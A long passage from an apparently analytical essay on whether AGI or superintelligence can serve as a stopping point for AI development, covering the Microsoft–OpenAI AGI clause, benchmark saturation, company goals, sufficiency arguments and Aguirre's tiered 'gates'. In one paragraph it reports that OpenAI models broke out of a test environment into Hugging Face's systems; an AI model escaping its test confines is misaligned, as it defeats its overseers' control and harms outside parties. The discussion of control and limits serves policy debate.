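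Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their arrangement in October 2025, after nearly a year of negotiations that Fortune (2025) describes as tense. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to products and models, including models built after AGI, through 2032 whatever the panel found. The announcement did not name the experts or the test they would apply.

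The panel lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced the agreement. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) states that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The new terms do not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

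As a stopping criterion, the clause was more complete than any of the definitions above. It had a measured quantity and a trigger level (at least after 2023), an action and, by the end, an outside decider. It had no release condition, since nobody planned for a declaration of AGI to be withdrawn. But the action would only have moved rights and money from one company to the other. Once the panel agreed that it had reached AGI, OpenAI could have immediately begun training a larger model, with more of its own revenue to spend on it.

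### Who thinks AGI has arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He was less definite in an interview with Stratechery, where he said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He was most impressed that Astra can use a computer as a person does, through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, test or standard of evidence.

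A more careful case had appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and related fields at the University of California, San Diego. They argue that general intelligence requires breadth across many domains and reasonable depth in each. In their view, it does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of working or superhuman ability, because no person has all of these and people still count as generally intelligent. They think we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge one another, and that the language models of early 2026 already qualified by that standard. Their evidence ranges from conversation that passes for human to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

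The psychologist Gary Marcus rejects such claims. In answer to Huang, he pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on. The AGI Society reports that they would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from following a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Most people would fail at several of them, so Chen and his co-authors could fairly object that they test superhuman breadth. On Alison Gopnik's view, no system could either reach AGI or fall short of it. Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other.

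Others object to Brockman's evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI launched Astra without a result on one of its own tests of economic work, even though its charter defines AGI by economic work. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), the technology columnist M. G. Siegler complains that his computer still can't arrange his mother's journey home from the airport.

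People who believe that AGI has arrived generally cite what the systems can do, while people who deny it cite the systems' failures. Both lists are accurate, and they are compatible as long as nobody has specified how many failures a general intelligence may have.

### A hard target, passed

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. The problems were meant to be very difficult, with answers that a computer can check. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the tier as saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

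The target was precise and hard, and it avoided arguments about what intelligence means. AI scores rose from near the bottom to near the top in fourteen months. OpenAI then carried on, and within days of the launch it disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had then helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society noted on 10 September that the proof still awaited independent scrutiny. Nobody had broken a promise, because nobody had ever proposed that mathematical AI should stop at Tier 4. Epoch had built the tier to measure ability, and when AI scores near the top of a test, researchers usually build a harder one.

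People often call this moving the goalposts and usually accuse sceptics of it, but definitions of AGI have also become easier to meet. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, expected a generally intelligent machine to "grease a car" as well as read Shakespeare, and a later test asked a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with objects. OpenAI (2025) also used an easier definition in a court filing against Elon Musk, describing AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans" and leaving out the charter's "most economically valuable work".

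Raising the standard is sometimes right. Examiners use the bar exam because a person who passes it can probably do legal work. Mitchell doubts that the same score means the same thing for a machine, which may have been trained on very similar questions. If she is right, researchers should look for a better exam. Scientists are supposed to revise their tests, but a rule meant to stop someone doesn't bind them if they can revise it at the last moment.

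### Why none of these lines has stopped anyone

The usual explanation is that AGI is too vague, but this is only part of the problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare AGI with privacy and fairness, which people disagree about because they value different things. Vagueness prevents people from agreeing that the line has been crossed, and it makes for bad law. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". But two precise targets, Turing's 70 per cent and FrontierMath Tier 4, worked no better. Systems passed both, and development went on as before.

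Another explanation is that machine abilities are too uneven to cross any line all at once. The AGI Society's figures for Astra are 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 on AutomationBench. Suppose a rule had set the bar at 70 on these tests. Astra would be just past it if the rule used the average, which is 70.5, well past it if one score was enough, and far short of it if every score had to reach 70. The average also means little, because the tests have different scales. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal and leaves plenty of room for argument afterwards, but it is still possible to choose one. Somebody could rate AI by its most dangerous ability, for example, much as engineers rate a chain by its weakest link.

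Turing, Nilsson, Morris, Chollet and Hendrycks proposed ways of recognising human-level AI, but none of them made reaching it a reason for a developer to stop. That omission better explains why people did not treat it as a finish line. The evidence is only circumstantial, because no developer has ever promised to stop at AGI and then reached it, so nobody knows whether such a promise would hold.

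The Microsoft clause is the closest thing to a test of attaching an action to the AGI threshold, and it suggests that doing so creates a new problem, because those who judge whether the threshold has been reached have an interest in the answer. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by delaying the declaration. Fletcher and Khan observe that a contractual threshold changes both sides' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward postponement or deliberate ambiguity. Musk also had an interest when he claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era a little over four months after the clause was gone, when saying so no longer harmed anyone's interests. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI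 was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, who quotes these remarks, calls it marketing.

Financial interest can't explain everything, since Chen and Gopnik have no known financial stake in the answer and still disagree completely. It does explain why the parties with the most at stake preferred a date to a definition. Crossing the line would have moved billions of dollars between OpenAI and Microsoft. They first defined it as a sum of money, then left the decision to a panel, and finally replaced it with the year 2030, which they are unlikely to dispute. Of the four explanations, the missing action best accounts for what has happened so far. If somebody supplies that action, financial interest will be the main concern.

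### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to search for a line that marks the arrival of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that if AGI were as momentous as people say, its arrival should be obvious, as the first nuclear explosion was. Yet when OpenAI released o3 that spring, commentators disagreed about whether it was AGI, and daily life continued as before.

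Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability does not change the world by itself. Businesses have to find uses for a new technology, build products around it, retrain people and rearrange their work, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. No level of capability therefore brings sudden economic effects. Defining AGI by its effects, for instance as AI that has doubled the growth of output, would preserve its importance, but people could then recognise it only in retrospect, too late to prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the harm a system can do depends on the power people give it as well as on its capability, and that people can control that power separately. They conclude that companies and governments would learn nothing about what to do next from a declaration of AGI.

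September 2026 went largely as they would have predicted. Siegler wrote on the day of Astra's launch that "nothing is going to change overnight".

However, some capabilities have consequences even if businesses haven't adopted them. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had to reorganize its work for this to happen, and nobody had decided to give the models that power. AI can also help build AI without outside customers. Earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training of Astra, a first for OpenAI. If such work speeds up the next round, a developer could see rapid change internally before the rest of the economy has adapted. These cases count against the claim that no threshold matters, but they don't show that AGI is the one that does, because a model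 can be a formidable hacker or a useful research assistant and still fail half the tests in this section.

A better reply is that a line can be useful even if nothing changes at the point where it is drawn. People's judgement doesn't suddenly improve on their eighteenth birthday, but most countries let them vote from then because a society needs a line somewhere and eighteen is close enough. Developers could likewise agree to stop at a defined score and hold a review, even if the score marks no natural boundary. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't rule this out. But the voting age works because anyone can check a date of birth without dispute, and the people being judged don't set the test. AGI has neither advantage at present. Such an agreement would work better with a narrower quantity, chosen for the harm it is meant to prevent and measured by someone with nothing to gain from the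 result.

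## Goals beyond human level: superintelligence and a better world

OpenAI had been aiming past AGI for twenty months when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". A month earlier, according to Time, he had guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a "long continuation" between it and superintelligence. He did not say where the continuation ends. In the post, Altman presents superintelligence mainly as a means to other goals (with it, "we can do anything else") and describes no level that would be enough for OpenAI.

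### What the companies say they are building

On 21 January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, joined President Donald Trump at the White House to launch Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but "that's not the goal". He said the goal was artificial superintelligence, which would solve problems that people had never thought they could solve.

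Son is also the only one of these leaders to have put a number on superintelligence. In 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that it would be 10,000 times smarter than people. That figure needs a scale on which intelligence can be multiplied, and the best-known formal scale, Legg and Hutter's measure, has a maximum, which is the score of the ideal agent AIXI. If people scored 1 per cent of that maximum, no machine could score more than 100 times as high as they do. Son's figure is possible on this scale only if people score 0.01 per cent of the maximum or less, and nobody has measured what they score.

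In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Although a single product suggests that the work could be finished, the company names no capability at which the advance would end. In an interview in late 2025, Sutskever compared the system he envisions to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little and can learn any job. By that description, the finished product would keep becoming more capable after its release.

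Meta's version concerns who will have superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, its chief executive, Zuckerberg (2025), expects the rest of the decade to determine whether superintelligence becomes a tool for individuals or "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". PPC Land's *Meta CEO unveils personal superintelligence vision for everyone* quotes the central promise, that people will direct this power "towards what they value in their own lives". In a 6,500-word letter, Zuckerberg warned that if laboratories serving companies and governments take the lead, large institutions will gain power over individuals. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that he did not address a world where everybody has access but some have far more computing power than others. The letter provides for an auction of paid computing power.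 Anyone could count the people who have access to Meta's assistant, but that would not show whether it is superintelligent or whether Meta should keep improving it.

In November 2025, Microsoft said it was aiming for "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, described very capable systems that serve people, mostly specialise in particular fields such as medicine, and stay "within limits". The limits apply to the kind of system and how independently it can act, but he set no maximum for how capable it could be within a field. Fletcher and Khan note that Microsoft treats AGI as "a point on a journey to somewhere else".

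OpenAI's official mission still refers to AGI, although its research now aims at superintelligence. In *Ten years* (2025), written for the company's anniversary, Altman predicts that OpenAI is "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade, but he ends by restating the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He repeated that wording in the principles of April 2026. The mission still applies despite the change of target because it has always required that everyone benefit, which building AGI, or something far beyond it, does not guarantee.

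### A floor without a ceiling

Most of these companies use "superintelligence" in roughly Nick Bostrom's sense. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that barely meets this definition is superintelligent, and so is one that surpasses that machine by as much as that machine surpasses people. The definition therefore sets a minimum for developers to reach but doesn't specify when they should stop.

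In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave a reason to expect that AI development would not stop at the minimum, even though a builder could choose to stop there. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it would design machines better than people can, including a better version of itself, and that version could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile" enough to tell them how to control it.

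In Good's conclusion, human work on AI ends, but the machines would carry on designing. His proviso that the machine be docile is therefore the most important part of the argument, since people who no longer do the designing can stop it only if the machines obey. His paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction".

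The argument is weaker than it looks as a proof that intelligence has no maximum. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine rates 10 on some scale and designs a successor that rates 12. If each later gain is half as large as the one before, the ratings run 12, 13, 13.5, 13.75 and so on. There is always another improvement, but no machine reaches 14. Good showed that a machine able to improve AI would have no obvious last step, but not that the steps would stay large. Whether they do depends on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find, which is an empirical question.

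Physics gives us reason to expect any upper limit on intelligence to be well above the human level. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Because a processor cycle isn't equivalent to a thought, this comparison can't show how intelligent machines could become, but it does make it unlikely that evolution happened to stop at the highest level possible.

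One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, advises people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts do not agree on any. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers about this principle. Roman Yampolskiy compared it to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case, and argued that people who prepare for maximally capable AI will still be well prepared if AI turns out to be less capable. Dan Weld agreed that scientists should not make unjustified assumptions, but he worried that the principle implied an imminent danger from superhuman machines, which would distract from job losses and from terrorists using AI.

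The phrase "upper limits" can refer to how capable AI could become or how capable people should let it become. The principle addresses only the first. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president of IBM Research, moved from the first to the second when he supported the principle because he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Yampolskiy's reasoning points toward such limits, because nature may not stop AI at a safe level, and anyone who wants it to stop there has to arrange that deliberately.

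### The order that renamed AI

Bostrom's definition of "superintelligence" excluded every machine that existed when he wrote it. On 29 September 2026, the US government began using almost the same word for all AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had complained to the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his social media followers choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day.

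The order covers the same systems as before. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order borrows the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. A program that recommends films fits that definition, so super intelligence, as federal agencies use the term, has existed for decades.

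Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anyone who reads about their ban alongside an agency's website could reasonably think it covers ordinary AI such as spam filters. Trump's term was "an existing term of art", as Croxton (2026) observes in *'Super Intelligence'*, and only a space separates the two terms in writing. Writers don't use the space consistently. The summary above Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's guide to the order, spells the new term as one word, while the text below spells it as two.

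The legal damage is small so far. Dickey stresses that the order does not change statutes or existing contracts, and Congress can define a word however it likes in a particular law. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the definition of AI. If Congress gave the new term the old meaning throughout federal law, anyone drafting a ban would need another name for what it forbids. Using another name would be wise anyway, and describing the forbidden system by what it can do would be better still. The political damage may be greater, because voters and legislators argue about a ban by its name long before they read its definitions.

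### Cures and growth

Some people in the field describe their goal as a certain state of the world, with AI as the means of reaching it. Such a goal can be met even if AI capability has no upper limit, just as someone crossing a river is done when they reach the other side, even if the boat could be better.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed example from the head of an AI company. He avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. A developer could run millions of copies of it, each working at ten or more times human speed. He expects this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. The results would include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of at least 95 per cent in cancer deaths, the prevention of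 Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20 per cent economic growth a year. Ten years of that growth would multiply output by about 6.2, which he says would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person to roughly China's current level.

It would be easy to tell whether most of this had happened. Cancer kills roughly 600,000 people a year in the United States, so a 95 per cent reduction would leave about 30,000 deaths a year, and registries already count them. Statisticians already publish growth rates. The lifespan target is harder to confirm, since even a 90-year-old who took a successful drug tomorrow would need another 60 years to reach 150. "Biological freedom", Amodei's phrase for people's control over their own weight, appearance and reproduction, has no obvious measure.

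Reaching these targets would not oblige anyone to stop developing AI, and Amodei does not suggest that it should. But his essay implies more than most about what level of AI would be enough, because he first specifies a level and then lists what it could achieve. If he is right, that level is enough for everything on the list. He also argues that experiments on living cells, clinical trials and human institutions would slow even a very intelligent system, so a more intelligent one might not deliver the cures much sooner.

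Using such a list to decide when AI is good enough can mislead, because an aim may go unmet for reasons other than a lack of AI capability. Tuberculosis has been curable for more than seventy years and still kills over a million people a year, mainly because the drugs do not reach everyone who needs them for as long as they need them. A developer who promised to continue until nobody died of curable diseases might train model after model without addressing that cause. Before treating an unmet aim as a reason to build more capable AI, somebody has to show that more capable AI is what is missing.

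### A world with nothing left to invent

Bostrom's "technological maturity" is much further off. He defines it as having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". AI is one of the technologies that would mature, leaving no substantial improvement to make. Reaching this goal would therefore end AI development without anyone having to order a stop, which is true of few other goals.

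That also makes maturity useless as a reason to stop earlier, and people would have trouble recognising it. A civilisation that has made no important invention for a thousand years may have run out of possible inventions, or it may have lost interest, banned research or followed one line of technology into a dead end. The difference matters a great deal to Bostrom, who counts permanent stagnation below maturity as one way humanity could lose its future, but people living through such a period might not be able to tell the two apart. Perhaps a superintelligence could work out the physical limits and show that existing machines were close to them, but people would have to trust it to be right.

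A technologically mature world could still be a tyranny. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that things go well and considers what people would do in a "solved world". He thinks losing paid work is the easier problem, since machines could also remove the reasons for much of what people do in their spare time. People might keep reading to their children or going to the gym, but the usual reasons would be gone if a robot's reading was better for the child and a pill had the same effect as exercise. He considers what could still give life value, including pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves, as in a game. Traditions and relationships can also supply purposes. For example, a promise to a friend may require that you keep it yourself.

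These questions bear on what counts as "enough" because they concern a downside of success. Anyone who finds Bostrom's answers unconvincing has a reason to stop short of the solved world, even if the machines are perfectly safe. His answers, if convincing, offer reassurance about that world but don't identify a level of AI at which to stop.

### Safety first, then time to think

Ord puts safety before any picture of the good life. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He considered AI the largest source of this risk, with about a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe. He thinks humanity should aim for "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low.

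The second half of that definition is more demanding than it seems. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent. Even if people cut the risk to one in a thousand per century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries would be only 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To be secure for a very long time, people have to keep reducing the risk.

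Nobody can measure the current level of existential risk directly. Ord's figures are careful judgements, and he presents them as such. Surviving a century wouldn't show that the risk was low, because even at a risk of one in six per century, most centuries would pass without a catastrophe. A claim to have reached existential security would therefore have to rest on evidence about the causes of risk, for example that developers can control the most capable AI systems and that no single laboratory could release an engineered plague. Ord doesn't ask people to give up advanced technology, and thinks the problem is that they lack the wisdom to match their power. AI that reduced the other risks might even help, but existential security would require delaying any step in AI development that raised the total risk above a very low level.

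Ord's next step after security is the "long reflection", a period, possibly lasting centuries, in which people work out what kind of future is worth wanting before they do anything irrevocable to bring it about. Most of life could continue meanwhile, including much work on AI, such as a better system for diagnosing disease, which people could withdraw if they changed their minds. But until the reflection was over, nobody could hand control of the economy or the army to machines that could not later be overruled.

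In effect, this limits a type of AI until people have thought enough, though philosophers have been disagreeing about the good life for well over two thousand years. Ord does not require unanimity, but without it somebody has to declare the reflection complete. The economist Robin Hanson also objects that preventing all irrevocable change for centuries would take something like a world government, which would itself be hard to undo. His objection is serious if the reflection is an enforced era with a start and a finish, but weaker if it is only a habit of postponing irreversible decisions where people can.

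The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped develop the idea of the long reflection, has since proposed a nearer target called "viatopia", from the Latin for "way". It is a state from which society can steer itself towards a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He contrasts it with utopia, which requires people to know the destination already, and with fixing one problem after another without a destination in mind. He suggests that in viatopia the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral outlooks would flourish, a wide range of futures would remain open and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

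Observers could recognise parts of this, such as whether opposition parties win elections or whether one company controls the only advanced AI. They would notice the loss of one of these conditions sooner than they could certify that all of them were in place. But viatopia doesn't correspond to any level of AI capability. Two worlds could have identical AI systems, and in one of them a small group might use the systems to rule everybody else. MacAskill's goal may require developers to slow down at some points and may favour faster work on AI that helps people reason and negotiate. A society that reached it would be well placed to decide, among other things, whether to build more capable machines.

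### The case for no end point

Accelerationists think the search for a final level is a mistake. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Safe Superintelligence Inc., set out the view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wants people to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". His slogans contain an argument whose premises deserve separate answers.

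He begins by arguing that societies that stop growing start fighting over what they have, and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources run out, which leaves technology. History supports him, since most people were very poor until technology made sustained growth possible. Growth may be the right policy for centuries, but it cannot continue to "infinity", whether or not anyone chooses an end point. At 2 per cent a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, and the visible universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. The writer Holden Karnofsky used similar arithmetic in 2021 to argue that present growth rates cannot last.

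Andreessen also calls intelligence the ultimate engine of progress, so that more of it improves everything else. But more intelligence speeds progress toward whatever goal it is given, so Russell's worry about badly stated objectives applies here. Andreessen's premise holds only if people can control what the additional intelligence is used for. Accelerationists usually assume they can, while others want to see it demonstrated.

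His most emotive premise is that holding back an AI that could have prevented a death is "a form of murder". People who favour a pause do owe an answer to patients who would die during it. But the same reasoning requires counting the people a reckless release would kill, and the result depends on how large that risk is. The premise also supports hurrying only towards AI that can prevent deaths. Once AI had prevented every death it could, the premise would give no reason to build anything more capable.

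Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. Chemists did find substitutes for the refrigerants that destroyed the ozone layer, which supports him, but manufacturers had much less reason to switch before governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the old chemicals. Repair also takes time and people who can do it, so technology can't be relied on to fix an error that leaves nobody able to correct it.

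Some accelerationists also appeal to physics. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, argues that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use ever more energy, and that people should go along with this tendency. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that the tendency is good, since cancer cells are also very effective at capturing energy.

Andreessen's best argument borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. By the same reasoning, nobody choosing a final level of AI today can know what people would have done with more capability. A committee deciding in 1950 how much computing power was enough would have thought about ballistics and payrolls, and could hardly have foreseen medical scanners or video calls. This is a strong argument against a permanent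 limit, but a much weaker one against a limit that people can raise once they have learned what lies beyond it and how to control it.

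## The case that limited AI is enough

A limit on AI that people can raise later is easier to accept if they lose little by keeping to it. The moral idea behind this is sufficiency. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally about money is that everyone has enough, even if some people have more than others. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource, such as medicine, to survive, when only forty units exist. If the units were divided equally, each person would get four and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

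In Frankfurt's sense, people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with what they have. They may agree that more would improve their lives, but they have no strong reason to pursue it. He distinguishes this from another sense of "enough", in which any more would be harmful. The case for limited AI relies on both senses, because its supporters think that beyond some point more capability is unnecessary and dangerous.

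*Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) notes that Frankfurt's standard of contentment may differ between people with different aims and circumstances. This causes no trouble with money, since each person can stop seeking more at a different point. But a limit on AI would apply to everyone, and what is enough for a healthy majority may not be enough for people with illnesses that no existing drug can treat.

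### Relinquishment and the "enough point"

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a similar case about technology in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that a single accident or malicious person could do enormous harm. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and even stop seeking some kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He also thought that people's material needs have a limit.

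The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered him within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), arguing that these developments were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. The history of biological weapons gives each of them some support. The 1972 treaty against these weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. But the United States kept to the treaty, and few people think it would have been safer if it had resumed making them.

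The environmental writer Bill McKibben warned in *Enough* (2003) that the same three technologies could take humanity past a point of no return. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *ENOUGH*, he looked for a stopping place, which he called an "enough point", and urged people to survey the present world and call it "good enough". In *When More Is Less*, Cloer asked him how a person could develop a sense of enough, and he recommended some quiet time in the day to think about what actually makes you happy. That advice may help someone who buys too much, but regulators can't measure a personal sense of enough.

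Twenty years later McKibben, in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, applied the idea to chatbots. He wrote that "humans are good enough" and backed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He addressed the benefit that AI's defenders cite most often, predicting the shapes of proteins to speed up drug development. He conceded that some people might die waiting for a drug if scientists needed another generation or two to do this without AI, but he thought avoiding extinction mattered more. Protein prediction is an odd example, because the program that does it does nothing else, so people can have it without the kind of AI that might cause extinction.

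Soft Machines' *Not Enough (Yet)*, a blog post about the 2003 book, raises a stronger objection. It cites Vaclav Smil's estimate that farmers without artificial fertiliser could feed only 40 per cent of the world's population on current diets, or 50 per cent on frugal ones. Manufacturers burn large amounts of fossil fuel to make that fertiliser, so people can't give it up, but they can't keep making it the same way for ever either. This is a good argument against the view that the world already has enough technology. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that limited AI is enough, since limited AI might help chemists find a cleaner process.

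### The premises, and the benefits still unused

The narrower argument has three premises: moderately capable or specialised AI can provide most of the benefits people want, most of the danger comes from systems beyond that level, and developers can build the useful systems without also building the dangerous ones. If all three are true, people can stop early and give up little.

If the largest benefits come late, stopping early means missing them, though it may still be wise. If serious danger comes early, limited AI offers less protection than its supporters hope. And if the same work produces both the benefits and the danger, no stopping point provides the benefits without the danger.

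The economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, has given the boldest estimate of how much existing AI could still provide. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, quotes him as saying that the models of GPT-4's generation were "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Webb imagined that developers would train nothing bigger but would keep refining models of that size. That limit would probably have allowed many of the reasoning models that followed.

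In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had people and GPT-4 judge which tasks in American jobs a language model could make much faster without loss of quality. The model alone could do this for about 15 per cent of tasks, and the model with additional software could do it for between 47 and 56 per cent. At least two thirds of the potential gain therefore depended on software that people could write without a better model. These figures are based on judgements about tasks, not measurements of work.

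The economist Daron Acemoglu was far less hopeful. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years, partly because businesses would find few tasks profitable to automate in that time. He and Webb could both be roughly right if most of the gain comes after the first decade, as it did with electricity.

The unused benefits of existing models may be large but still only a small share of what AI could provide. If these models eventually raised world output by half, they would add about $38 trillion a year, less than 6 per cent of the $674 trillion rise in Russell's example. Frankfurt would probably reject this comparison and ask whether the gain reaches people who do not have enough. On his view, a modest gain that reached them could matter more than a huge one that went to the rich.

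### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, has turned the argument into a detailed set of rules. He thinks the most acute danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means carrying out tasks with many steps without much human oversight. Generality means being able to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't specifically trained to do. Intelligence, in his use, means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a brilliant system that only answers questions leaves people to act on the answers. A system with all three properties could replace people altogether.

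He would tie the rules for each system to how many of these properties it has:

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within set bounds |
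| 4 | Exceeds a cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Although Aguirre calls for closing the "gates" to AGI, his third tier would let a developer build it with official approval. But he asks for a guarantee that includes a kill switch nobody can remove, and no developer can yet give such a guarantee for a general agent.

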